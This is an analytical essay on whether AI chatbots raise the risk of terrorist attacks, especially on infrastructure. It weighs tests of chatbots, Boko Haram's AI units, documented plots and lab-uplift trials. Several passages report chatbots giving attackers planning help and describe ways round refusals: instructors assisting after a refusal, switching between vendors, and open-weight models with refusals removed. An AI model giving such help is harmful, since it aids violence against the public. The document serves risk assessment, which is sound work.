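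The pilot is better evidence on this point than GAO's tests because it at least has a baseline. That baseline comes from an AI agent searching for a limited time, so the pilot would overstate the models' help to a patient person who searches better than the agent and understate it for an impatient teenager who searches worse. The benchmark also compares texts, while uplift in the full sense depends on what people achieve, and a richer answer does not necessarily make its reader more able to carry out an attack. The count of 15 models includes any model that crossed the line at least once in about 92 answers, so it shows how widespread the ability is, not how often a user would get such an answer.

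Hadley also thinks the objection relies on a mistaken view of how a model helps, in which a single paragraph gives a person an ability they lacked. In Hadley's view, a long conversation can cause harm gradually, by correcting a misunderstanding, overcoming a hesitation or making someone feel that another party takes the project seriously. This is plausible and fits with how tutoring works, but the pilot used only single questions, so it provides no evidence about long conversations. Part of Hadley's argument is about motivation. Greater motivation would raise the number of attempts in the formula for expected harm, and neither GAO nor Tech Against Terrorism measured that number.

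A third study bears a little on motivation. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns against online abuse, worked with CNN to test ten chatbots on 18 scenarios in November and December 2025, with researchers posing as 13-year-olds who were planning violence. The scenarios covered school shootings, assassinations and synagogue bombings, but not attacks on infrastructure. The chatbots gave "actionable assistance" in about 75% of responses and discouraged violence in 12%, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Claude discouraged the user in 76% of responses, which implies an average of about 5% for the other nine. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. The study measured assistance rather than uplift, so its total can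 include answers that anyone could have found by searching. The rarity of discouragement is the more useful finding here, because a chatbot, unlike a search engine, could try to talk users out of violence.

GAO answered the objection by pointing to speed, and suggested that the platforms could also raise ideas that basic research would not readily turn up. Speed can matter even when every fact is public, because people may lose heart or be noticed during a long preparation. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone planning alone has a 10% chance each week of giving up or getting caught. After six weeks, 53% of such people would still be going. If a chatbot cut the planning to a single day, almost 99% would get through it, and expected harm would rise by a factor of about 1.9 even if the plans were no better. If the weekly chance were only 2%, the factor would be about 1.1.

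Speed in planning therefore matters most for people who are easily discouraged or who attract attention, and least for those who are committed and discreet. The calculation also covers only the planning stage. Obtaining materials or learning to build something may take months with or without a chatbot, and people can give up or get caught then too. Saving five weeks would change a great deal if the whole effort took six weeks, but much less if it took forty.

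As the objection holds, most of the individual facts are probably online. But a chatbot also gathers them, fills gaps and answers questions. Whether that matters depends on how many would-be attackers currently fail at those steps, which none of these tests measured.

### From answers to attacks

In the formula, the tests bear on whether a model will help and whether its information is any good. A persistent user seems almost certain to get a model to help. GAO's investigators got help from all four of the most popular chatbots, and the pilot found models that refused almost nothing. An estimate of expected harm should therefore assume that today's safeguards may stop many casual attackers but won't stop a determined one from getting some planning help.

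Specialists approved of the technical content in GAO's plans, and graders at Tech Against Terrorism judged many answers better than what a search produced. Under the 1/p ceiling, though, good information adds little for people who can already make a workable plan, as GAO's investigators probably could. The pilot's baseline was an AI agent standing in for a competent searcher. Neither project included beginners working alone, for whom planning help might matter most.

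The tests did not cover the remaining steps of an attack. Nobody bought restricted materials, built a working device or entered a protected site. GAO did get some evidence about access when it visited sites and found walls that a plan had missed. Researchers could safely study some of the physical work by using harmless substitutes in the kind of controlled trial that Anthropic calls for in its objection.

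Representative August Pfluger asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to review how AI has changed the ability of violent extremists to conduct terrorist activities. GAO told MeriTalk that it had accepted the request and was waiting for staff to become free. The review would have to look at what extremists have done. It would have some material, since Tech Against Terrorism counts over 30 publicly known cases of terrorist, extremist or mass violence in which AI gave practical help.

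## How attackers have used AI so far

There is much less evidence of how attackers have used AI than of how chatbots respond to testers, who can ask anything and publish the answers. Attackers seldom explain how they worked, and police release only part of what they find. The fullest account comes from north-east Nigeria, where a Cambridge researcher interviewed former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram.

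### Boko Haram's AI units

Boko Haram emerged in the early 2000s, and the conflict around it has killed about 43,000 people, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. Its two rival factions are Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which belongs to the wider Islamic State network, and JAS.

Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy, who had worked on the group for almost a decade, held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in 2025 and early 2026. She published what they said about AI in July 2026. Until then, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, the prevailing view was that jihadists were adopting AI slowly and mostly for propaganda.

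The former members said the group began using AI in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. Foreign instructors, some linked to Islamic State, came to the camps to train selected commanders. Between 30 and 50 leaders and chosen fighters attended one session. The instructors supplied laptops, set up accounts and gave further help afterwards, including when a chatbot refused to answer. The group used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and the Chinese model DeepSeek, so if one company's model refused a request, the group could try another.

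Both factions then set up dedicated AI units, usually of five to 20 people. One former JAS commander described a unit of 23 working from a solar-powered room, according to NDTV's *God Helped Us, So Will AI*. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools, so they sent questions to the unit, which queried the chatbots and replied with advice.

The units included engineers, weapons specialists and bomb-makers. Boko Haram was therefore giving chatbots to people who already had relevant skills and could recognise a bad answer and ask again. Many warnings about AI instead concern a lone novice.

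Members consulted chatbots before, during and after attacks. Beforehand, they asked about captured weapons, explosive devices and tactics. In one account, a commander uploaded pictures from a fighter's chest camera to ChatGPT during a battle and used the analysis to send new instructions. Afterwards, the units used chatbots to review what had gone wrong.

### What former members say changed

The former members credited AI with more powerful explosives, better armed drones and better-coordinated attacks. One of them recalled sending 200 fighters on an operation and losing 60. He said AI helped the group learn that sending only 20 sometimes made sense.

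If that is accurate, it could matter more than the improvement in any single attack. A force of 200 that attacks in groups of 20 can mount ten attacks instead of one, which raises the number of attempts in the formula for expected harm. But the former member did not say that 20 fighters achieved as much as 200 had. Losing nearly a third of a force might also have led to the same change without a chatbot.

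ISWAP used AI to work out how to get motorcycles across the trenches that soldiers had dug around their bases, but its fighters still had to practise. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that eighteen fighters died practising the manoeuvre and eight succeeded. A former commander told Juelich that "trial and error can kill you" and that AI gives accuracy, but in this case trial and error killed most of the fighters even though they had AI's advice. This is a clear example of attackers being limited by tacit knowledge, which they have to gain through practice.

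Boko Haram has also not used AI to move to a new class of weapon, although some former members were open to mass-casualty weapons. Juelich writes in Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* that the known cases have not reached the catastrophic level that AI companies and security services warn about. She adds that small gains can add up to new abilities, and says AI played an important part in one example, the group's work on armed drones.

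### How far to trust the testimony

Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, and she does not claim that any attacks would have been impossible without it. ASIS International quotes a stronger-sounding passage from her report that says parallel improvements "enabled complex operations" that no single improvement could have. The two statements are compatible because an operation may need several improvements at once even if AI is not the only possible source of them.

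AI's contribution is hard to judge mainly because it arrived together with human help. The instructors who taught commanders to use chatbots came through the same networks that have long carried weapons skills, drone knowledge and tactics between armed groups. If a faction's explosives improved after such a visit, the cause may have been the chatbot, the visitors or both, and former members who remember the visit and the improvement cannot easily tell which.

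ADF Magazine, which the US military's Africa Command publishes, describes the interviewees as mid-level commanders and technical specialists. They were the people most likely to have dealt with the AI units, so their accounts are informative about how the units worked but may exaggerate how much the rest of the group relied on the units. People may also overstate the importance of something an interviewer has come a long way to ask about.

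However, former members of the two factions described similar units and uses of AI, even though the factions are rivals and received their training through different contacts. Their accounts would be unlikely to agree if they were invented or distorted by wishful memory. The testimony is strong evidence that Boko Haram organised itself to use AI, but much weaker evidence of how much difference this made on the battlefield.

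Most of Boko Haram's AI use dates from 2024. AI companies say their safeguards have improved a good deal since then, and Juelich did not test whether the group's methods would still work. The models have also become far more capable, so a group that got past today's safeguards would get better help than Boko Haram did.

Graig Klein, who studies terrorism at Leiden University, told Modern Ghana for *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* that the interviews matched his research. He calls AI a "force multiplier" that improves what groups can already do and is less likely to produce new types of attack.

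### Collections of plots

Boko Haram holds territory, runs camps and can assign 20 people to work on laptops. Attackers in Europe and North America usually have none of these advantages. Europol's *EU TE SAT 2026* (2026) found that most terrorist attacks and plots in the European Union involved lone actors or small groups.

In October 2026, Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova of the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, published *Tell me how to make a bomb*, an analysis of twelve violent plots in Europe and North America. They included only plots in which people had used AI chatbots for operational purposes, such as preparing an attack, and left out cases where extremists had only made propaganda with AI. They compared the plots with experts' predictions about how terrorists might misuse AI.

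The institute has identified at least eleven such plots since the beginning of 2025. Europol, by comparison, recorded 45 terrorist attacks and 486 terrorism-related arrests in the European Union in 2025 alone. The two sources cover different places and use different definitions, so they can't give a meaningful share, but known AI-assisted plots look like a small part of the whole. The true number of AI-assisted plots is probably larger, since investigators may not look for chatbot use or may not disclose it. Police in Montreal, for example, arrested a teenager in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack. They alleged that the teenager had used AI in the planning but have revealed little about how.

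A collection that includes only AI-assisted plots also cannot show whether AI made them more likely to succeed. That would require a comparison with similar plots that did not use AI, and more plots of both kinds. Suppose six of twelve AI-assisted plots succeeded and three of twelve others did. Even if AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 40% of the time.

The collections are more useful for showing what people want from a chatbot. Small Wars Journal (2025) describes a separate database of plots and attacks from 2025, which sorts uses of AI into learning, visualising an attack and refining tactics through conversation. Learning covered subjects from secrecy to explosives. The conversations included step-by-step guidance on acquiring materials, so attackers have asked for help with more than planning.

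Lone attackers may also use chatbots as a substitute for human contacts. Rueben Dass, who studies terrorism in Singapore, told DW that people in conflict zones used to contact sympathisers through social media and urge them to attack. He sees lone actors turning to ChatGPT for some of the support these "virtual planners" gave, though he does not think AI has replaced them. An attacker who uses a chatbot avoids the risk of confiding in an undercover officer, but a company may be storing the conversation.

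Tech Against Terrorism keeps the largest count, with more than 30 cases in its incident tracker as of July 2026. These cases involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. The death total includes everyone killed in attacks where somebody used AI at some point, whether or not they would have survived had AI not been used.

In one of the deadliest cases, a car bomb near the Red Fort in Delhi killed at least a dozen people and injured more than 20 in November 2025. According to The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026), Tech Against Terrorism linked the plot to a cell aligned with al-Qaeda, whose "in-house engineer" had used ChatGPT and YouTube to research explosives and how to build a device. Even without AI, the cell had an engineer and YouTube, and nobody has shown whether he would have failed without ChatGPT.

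Hadley, the organisation's director, is surely right to warn that the tracker will lag behind actual use, because arrests and prosecutions reflect what people did months or years earlier. But as chatbots become as common as search engines, they will turn up in more investigations even if they give attackers no advantage. A rising count would therefore be good evidence that attackers use AI, but not that AI makes them more dangerous.

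### The Las Vegas explosion

On 1 January 2025 a rented Tesla Cybertruck exploded outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. The driver, Matthew Livelsberger, had shot himself just before the explosion. Seven other people suffered minor injuries. The FBI described the case as an apparent suicide by a decorated combat veteran.

Las Vegas police found that Livelsberger had asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition and whether certain purchases were legal in the days before the explosion. Sheriff Kevin McMahill said it was the first case he knew of on American soil in which somebody had used ChatGPT to help build a particular device. OpenAI said the chatbot had given information already publicly available on the internet and had warned against harmful or illegal activity.

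Livelsberger was an active-duty master sergeant in the US Army's Special Forces, with many years of service and combat experience. He could hire a vehicle, buy what he wanted legally and drive to a place open to the public, and he did not need accomplices or an escape plan. Every step that might have stopped another attacker was easy for him, so under the 1/p ceiling a chatbot could add little.

The device did not suggest that AI had improved Livelsberger's work much either. An official from the federal agency that investigates explosions said it was less sophisticated than he would have expected from someone with that military experience. Livelsberger may have wanted a spectacle more than many casualties, in which case the device's simplicity is weak evidence of his abilities. Either way, ChatGPT seems to have saved him some searching, though he could have found the same facts elsewhere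 if it had refused.

### Efficiency or transformation

Sceptical terrorism researchers have made a stronger version of Klein's "force multiplier" argument at greater length. They accept that terrorists use generative AI and will use it more, but they argue that it makes existing activities quicker and cheaper without giving terrorists fundamentally new abilities.

The sceptics judge a technology's appeal to terrorists by what it can do, how easy it is to get and what effect it has. Chatbots are easy to get, but the sceptics think they mostly help people make better use of information that was already available. Terrorists could study targets from a laptop long before chatbots, using maps, images and official websites. People have imagined many scenarios in which a chatbot devises a new method of attack, but there is little evidence that anyone has used one to find a method that was not already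 known.

The history of terrorism partly supports the sceptics. Terrorists have usually been quick to adopt new communication technology, from newspapers to social media, but conservative about weapons, preferring what is cheap, reliable and close at hand. Al-Qaeda put significant resources into chemical, biological and radiological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s without demonstrating a serious operational capability. Western leaders then warned of devastating cyberattacks by terrorists, while attackers were using knives and vehicles. The sceptics point out that nobody can confidently attribute a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. They worry that money and attention devoted to imagined catastrophes will leave less for ordinary counterterrorism.

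Many analysts hold similar views. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, forecasts that AI's effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary" and that terrorists will rely overwhelmingly on commercial models and widely available tools.

Juelich's study weakens the sceptics' argument about internet access. Sceptics had described terrorists' uptake of AI as limited, suggested that jihadists might distrust it, and noted that internet access remains scarce in some of the countries worst affected by terrorism. In Chad, for example, only 13% of people were online in 2025. But Boko Haram, which operates around Lake Chad, got online using a solar-powered room and equipment from abroad. A group does not need widespread internet access if 20 members can answer everyone's questions.

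The study gives much less reason to doubt the claim about efficiency. Most of what the former members described, such as stronger explosives, smaller raids and repairs to captured weapons, improved on things Boko Haram already did. The drones are a harder case, since members said AI had helped them learn how to arm drones. Juelich also writes that the Houthis, the armed movement in Yemen, used Claude Code to write guidance software for a rocket instead of employing a software engineer. Replacing a scarce specialist comes closer to transformation than speeding up a search does, although the Houthis already had rockets. She cites Anthropic research that found models could do some military and intelligence tasks that only a few highly trained experts could do before.

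Hadley accepts nearly all of the sceptics' reasoning but concludes that terrorists' preference for simple tools should make us worry more. If they like tools that are cheap, simple, available and easy to adapt, he argues, they should like an open-weight model that somebody has altered to stop it refusing requests. Such a model can run on private hardware, where no company can suspend the user's account, keep records or withdraw the model. He thinks this makes it close to an ideal technology for terrorists.

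Terrorists might adopt AI despite its sophistication, because a chatbot takes less skill to use than many older tools. Low cost and privacy also help explain why attackers might adopt it, but they don't show how much it would help them. Hadley concedes that the largest open-weight models need more computing power than an individual has at home, and that removing refusals can make a model perform worse. An attacker with modest means would therefore have to accept a less capable model or rely on somebody else to run a better one.

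There is also little sign so far that attackers have switched to models without safeguards. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported that by late September 2026, the largest public repository of models had more than 29,000 entries advertising models as uncensored or without safeguards. Yet Tech Against Terrorism's report that autumn found no evidence of terrorists or extremist groups using the models, apart from one extremist chatbot. This presumably refers to the modified models, since the organisation's own tracker includes plots involving ChatGPT. The finding is weak reassurance because use on private hardware would be hard to detect. But Boko Haram's members got what they wanted from ordinary commercial chatbots, and attackers have less reason to switch while that works.

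The two sides disagree less than their labels suggest, because more efficient attackers can carry out more attacks and kill more people, even if nobody gains a new ability. The distinction between efficiency and transformation matters more for rare, very large events, which more efficient versions of existing tactics would probably make only a little more likely.

### Infrastructure among the known cases

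Very few of the known cases concern the infrastructure that matters most here, such as power grids, water systems and nuclear sites. None of the following four was an AI-assisted attack on such a target. The Delhi bomb exploded near a historic monument, and the suspect in Montreal allegedly planned to attack a school. Former Boko Haram members talked mainly about fighting the army. The Las Vegas attacker chose a hotel, which falls under "commercial facilities" in the American list of critical infrastructure sectors, but damaging a hotel entrance does not cut off anybody's power or water.

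The absence is evidence against any claim that AI has already made such attacks common, but much weaker evidence about what AI could do, partly because there are so few cases of any kind. If none of the 30 or so cases in Tech Against Terrorism's tracker had involved infrastructure, and they were a random sample of AI-assisted plots, the true share aimed at infrastructure could still be as high as about 10% at the usual 95% confidence level. With only the twelve plots in the ICCT's analysis, it could be as high as 22%.

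Most terrorists choose targets other than infrastructure, with or without AI. If 5% of all plots were aimed at infrastructure, a sample of 30 plots would include no infrastructure plots about a fifth of the time, even if AI helped those plotters as much as it helped everyone else. Some people do plot against infrastructure, as in the 2024 Nashville substation case, but too few of them are known to compare those who used AI with those who did not.

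The record so far is not enough to estimate how much AI raises the chance or scale of a serious attack on infrastructure, and the argument for regulation needs that estimate. The record does show that attackers will ask chatbots for help when they can, and that an organised group with skilled members can use AI routinely. In the best-documented cases, AI helped people who already had weapons, training or colleagues with technical skills.

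## Materials and hands-on skill as limits on attackers

Attackers who have a plan but lack weapons, training or skilled colleagues must still get the materials it calls for and build something that works. These are the materials and building steps in the formula for expected harm. In the worked example, these steps had the lowest chances of success, but those figures were invented. Evidence about the real chances comes from court records, the history of weapons programmes and a few trials in which beginners did practical work with and without AI.

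### Materials

Attackers can copy a plan for free and in secret, but they also need materials, and the law controls some of the most dangerous ones. Buying materials takes money and time, and the seller may remember the buyer. Attackers who can't buy what they need must find someone to supply it, and that person may be working for the police.

Suppose, for illustration, that each person a plotter asks for help has a 10% chance of being an informant or calling the police. A plotter who needs to ask six people then has a 47% chance of exposure, while one who needs to ask only three has a 27% chance. These figures are correct only if the chances are independent, and in practice they are not, because one informant tends to introduce the plotter to others.

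That happened in Nashville in 2024. This account comes mostly from an FBI agent's sworn statement, unsealed along with the U.S. Department of Justice's *Motion to Seal Criminal Complaint* (2024). According to the FBI, Skyler Philippi, a 24-year-old from Columbia, Tennessee, was an accelerationist, someone who believes that society is beyond repair and that violence, including attacks on the power grid, can hasten its collapse. In June the FBI learned that he had told a paid informant he wanted to carry out a mass shooting. That informant introduced him to a second, who lived closer, and in July Philippi began talking to the second about electricity substations.

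He did not lack information. He had studied earlier attacks on the grid, was writing his own report on the subject and could look up possible targets on a public website. He also claimed to have spent about five months scouting power stations in Louisville, where he used to live. By mid-September he had decided to fly a drone carrying explosives into a substation in Nashville.

He turned to other people for nearly everything else. According to the FBI, he discussed the plot with two paid informants and three undercover employees. He asked one informant to steal railway equipment for a separate plan, and he asked the undercover employees for drone parts, explosives, a vehicle and lookouts. He bought one explosive material himself but gave it to the undercover employees to turn into devices, and they replaced it with something inert.

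Philippi also had trouble building the drone. He had sent the undercover employees a video showing how to assemble one, and he received the parts on 28 September. Three weeks later he told them the drone was almost finished. On 30 October, three days before the planned attack, he admitted that he was having trouble with it and asked whether they had another, and they brought him one.

Agents arrested Philippi near the substation on 2 November 2024, while he was preparing the drone and what he believed were live explosives. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Man Arrested and Charged with Attempting to Use a Weapon*, the FBI's director said the plan would have left thousands of Americans and facilities such as hospitals without power. On 9 September 2025 Philippi pleaded guilty to both charges, attempting to use a weapon of mass destruction and attempting to destroy an energy facility.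 The U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbia Man Pleads Guilty to Attempting to Use a Weapon* gives the maximum sentence as life in prison and the sentencing date as 8 January 2026.

The case fits the critics' objection well, with two reservations. First, Philippi came to the FBI's notice because he talked about a shooting, before he had asked anyone for materials. His need for parts and partners then kept him in contact with the FBI for months and supplied much of the evidence, but a more discreet person with the same needs might never have met an informant. Second, the FBI gave him things he might not have found elsewhere, so the case shows what he lacked but not whether he would have obtained it on his own. Without the undercover employees, he might have given up, found a real supplier or chosen a simpler attack.

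The FBI's account does not mention AI. A chatbot could have added little to his research and might have helped him fix the drone, but it could not have supplied the explosives.

Peter Karasev, an engineer from San Jose, California, had the materials and skill that Philippi lacked. He bombed two of the utility PG&E's electrical transformers in late 2022 and early 2023, causing widespread power cuts, and a judge sentenced him to ten years in prison. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Engineer Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison for Bombings of PG&E Transformers* refers to his "specialized knowledge in explosives" and to the vast quantity of bomb-making materials in his home. Two cases can't establish a pattern, and court records over-represent people who were caught. But the comparison suggests asking whether AI can bring someone like Philippi closer to Karasev's capabilities.

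### Why written instructions fall short

Part of the gap between the two men is tacit knowledge, the kind that is hard to get from a book, such as how to ride a bicycle or make pastry. Some of it is physical skill, such as knowing how hard to press, and the rest is judgment, such as noticing that something looks wrong before it fails. A text, or a model that produces text, is more likely to convey the judgment than the physical skill.

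In the best-known study of hands-on skill, the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser in the early 1970s. None of them managed to copy it from published papers alone, even though the builders were all professional physicists and the design was not secret. The laboratories that succeeded had been in personal contact with people who had already built one.

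The Soviet Union received a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs in 1945 but did not test its own until 1949. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued from this and other cases that nuclear weapons design depends heavily on tacit knowledge. But the Soviet Union also had to produce the plutonium, which makes the delay weaker evidence for their argument. Materials and skill both held the programme back, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

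The usual example of a terrorist group limited by materials and skill is Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult that had recruited trained scientists. Its members released anthrax in Tokyo in 1993, but nobody fell ill, partly because they had the wrong starting material and partly because they struggled with production. The cult also spent heavily on a chemical weapon, which killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Boko Haram has also been limited by a lack of hands-on skill, and some of its fighters died during motorcycle practice.

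These examples probably exaggerate the barrier to attacking infrastructure. Nuclear and biological weapons are among the hardest things anyone has tried to make, whereas much cruder methods can do damage that matters to a power company. Tacit knowledge limits complicated attacks but may hardly matter for simple ones.

### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

Researchers can test whether AI now supplies some of this skill. The largest public test took place in the summer of 2025, when the research organisation Active Site ran a study in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked for eight weeks on tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. Each participant had up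 to 39 four-hour sessions.

The team randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without the filters that normally catch dangerous requests, so those filters could not explain a poor result. Participants received goals but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

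The main measure, registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of general forecasting) had predicted 27% and 12%.

Too few people finished for the trial to rule out an effect of AI. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut success by about three-quarters or multiplied it by about two and a half. With a baseline of 6.6%, the largest improvement possible under the 1/p ceiling was about fifteenfold, and the trial makes an improvement close to that very unlikely.

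The AI group did a little better on single tasks. In that group, 69% grew cells without contaminating them, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the figures were 80% and 63%, and the difference was statistically significant. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and with fewer attempts. Hong and colleagues broke the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

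They then pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they added after seeing the results. Its best estimate was that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The worked example assumed that AI doubled the chance of building something successfully. Using 1.4 instead lowers the chance that an attempt with AI succeeds from 3.6% to about 2.5%, and the expected yearly harm from ten ordinary attempts from $18 million to $12.6 million. That is still two and a half times the $5 million baseline, mainly because the example also assumes better planning.

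### Why AI did not help more

One explanation is that the participants lacked tacit knowledge that no chatbot could give them. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because videos can show hand movements. Participants who used AI more did not do better at growing cells. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models had helped them, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

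When participants had to choose the pieces and supplies for assembling DNA, the models also frequently recommended the wrong ones. AI users first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but asked for the correct ones at about the same rate. An expert might have caught the errors, as Boko Haram's weapons specialists could, but a beginner has no way to recognize them.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, 2026) re-examined the transcripts for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND. They concluded that the models gave incorrect advice often enough that tacit knowledge cannot have been the only barrier. They also found that models from 2026 give more accurate advice than those from mid-2025.

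If the participants mainly lacked hands-on skill, a better model would not have helped them much, and the trial's result should still roughly hold. If bad advice held them back, the result is out of date, and the uplift from current models is probably larger than 1.4. The reanalysis at least partly supports the second explanation, but accurate advice in a transcript doesn't show that a beginner could carry it out.

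The trial's designers expected beginners to find growing cells difficult, because laboratory workers traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it. Tacit knowledge was therefore less of a barrier than the critics tend to assume. But the internet, through search engines and videos, had already lowered that barrier, which leaves less for AI to add.

Comparing Active Site's study with one on computer-based biology tasks suggests that how much AI helps depends heavily on whether the work is physical. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners with AI beat beginners without it on seven of eight benchmarks, and beat experts on three of the four that had expert scores. The comparison is loose because the two studies had different participants and tasks, but it is a reason not to treat a high score on written questions,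 or a convincing plan from a chatbot, as a measure of what someone can do in a laboratory. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* also describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers used AI heavily but got less help from it in the laboratory.

One of the organisers of the Active Site trial, writing for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that the result surprised most experts and led several to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. The organiser thinks the trial may understate what AI can do outside a study, since many participants were slow to learn how to use it. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to show a model what has gone wrong.

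Even a large uplift in a trial would not mean an equally large rise in danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters considered a future repeat of the trial in which AI multiplied success by five. They thought such a result would be accompanied by only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Righetti also estimated that the risk rose less than the number of capable people.

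### Robot dogs

Infrastructure is more like machinery than biology, and the most relevant public experiment with machinery tested whether Claude helped people work with a robot. In August 2025 Anthropic randomly divided eight employees, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four, only one of which could use Claude. Each team had a day to get a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with their own software, and finally with no human steering.

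According to Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), a team using Claude completed seven of eight robotics tasks, and a team without it completed six. On the tasks both completed, the Claude team took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. The team without it believed some false claims online, discarded the easiest method and got stuck until the organisers gave them a hint. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself.

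This is weak evidence about people in general. With only one team on each side, the team with Claude would have done better about half the time even if Claude had been useless. The participants used Claude every day at work, so the AI team was unusually good with it and the other team struggled unusually without it. Most of the tasks were also programming tasks, though their end result was a moving object, and only the first phase depended mainly on manual control.

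In *Project Fetch*, a follow-up without human teams, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) connected a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, to the robot and let it work with almost no help. The model took under ten minutes to finish the four tasks that both human teams had completed, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without it. But it still could not get the ball back reliably. People could do this with a controller after some practice, because they saw the ball drift and corrected for it.

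Ilie and colleagues warn that the result does not mean models have solved robotics, but think current models could probably manage the fetching with more time and better tools. A researcher with more robotics experience than the original volunteers wrote a program that fetched the ball. This roughly fits the idea of tacit knowledge. Within a year, AI went from helping with the parts that consist of code and documentation to doing them on its own, but it remained clumsy at the part that depends on feel.

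### Is the limit loosening?

No public trial has measured AI's effect on people's ability to attack infrastructure, so trials of growing cells and steering robots have to serve as imperfect analogies. Active Site's participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to set it up or obtain materials, which would be a large part of the problem for an attacker. They could also fail repeatedly without consequences. On the other hand, some attacks require far less skill than making a virus, and a committed attacker could practise for longer than eight weeks.

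People who think the limit is loosening can point first to better coaching. The trial's beginners mostly typed questions and read answers. A model that watches through a camera and speaks up could do more of what a mentor does. *Beyond the Desk* (2026), a set of interviews with scientists, suggests that there is legitimate demand for this. The scientists said they had often taught themselves practical skills by trial and error, and they wanted hands-free voice help, diagrams on a nearby screen and a warning when they were about to make a mistake. These are wishes rather than results, but none looks far-fetched given how models have improved since the trial.

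Coaching of that kind would help with judgment more than with dexterity. It could also make materials less of an obstacle. The AI group in the trial needed fewer attempts to grow cells successfully, and an attacker who needs fewer attempts has to buy less and ask fewer people. This is probably the most important way help with skill could matter for a physical attack, but none of the trials measured it.

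Cheap drones loosen the limit differently, by moving skill from the person to the machine. Somebody who buys a finished drone does not need to know how to build it, and software does much of the flying. This would be true without chatbots, so a good part of the change counts as baseline rather than uplift from AI models. AI may add to the change. Former Boko Haram members said it had done so for their drones, and the robot-dog experiments suggest it could do so for people who need to get unfamiliar hardware working. Philippi's difficulties show that a cheap machine and an instructional video were not enough for one determined person in 2024. With help from a current model, he might well have got his drone into the air.

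The case that AI is easing attackers' shortage of skill looks reasonable but modest so far, and it is strongest for troubleshooting and for tasks that software can take over. The case that it is easing their shortage of materials is much weaker, because attackers who get advice from AI still have to obtain explosives.

Reducing the uncertainty about skill would be fairly cheap. METR puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million and notes that adding another model costs little once the participants are there. The trial's organiser proposes running trials about twice a year, because four new frontier models came out during this one. A version that tested harmless mechanical and electrical repairs would be more directly relevant to infrastructure than anything published so far.

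## Access, coordination and the size of the damage

An attacker who has a plan, the materials and a working device must still reach the target and carry out the attack, which is the last step in the formula for expected harm. How hard this is depends on how much damage the attacker wants to do. Attackers have repeatedly cut off power to tens of thousands of people without needing AI. Blacking out a large part of a country for a week is harder because the attacker has to succeed in many places at about the same time.

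### Past attacks on power grids

In April 2013, unknown attackers damaged 17 large transformers at a substation in Metcalf, California. ASIS International's *Utility Attacks* (2014) put the damage at more than $15 million. Gerry Cauley, who then ran the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which enforces reliability standards for the grid, told a Senate committee that nobody lost power but that the attack showed significant damage was possible, The Washington Times (2014) reported. PG&E, the utility that owned the substation, then set aside $100 million to protect its substations, according to the trade publication Utility Dive, so the response cost several times as much as the damage.

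On 3 December 2022, unidentified attackers damaged two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, and about 45,000 customers lost power, according to the energy trade publication RTO Insider. Repairs took days. Claims Journal's *3 Washington State Electric Substations Vandalized* (2022) reported that three weeks later, vandals damaged three substations in Washington State and cut power to about 14,000 customers. That damage was easier to fix, and one of the utilities had reconnected 4,600 of its 7,300 affected customers before noon the same day.

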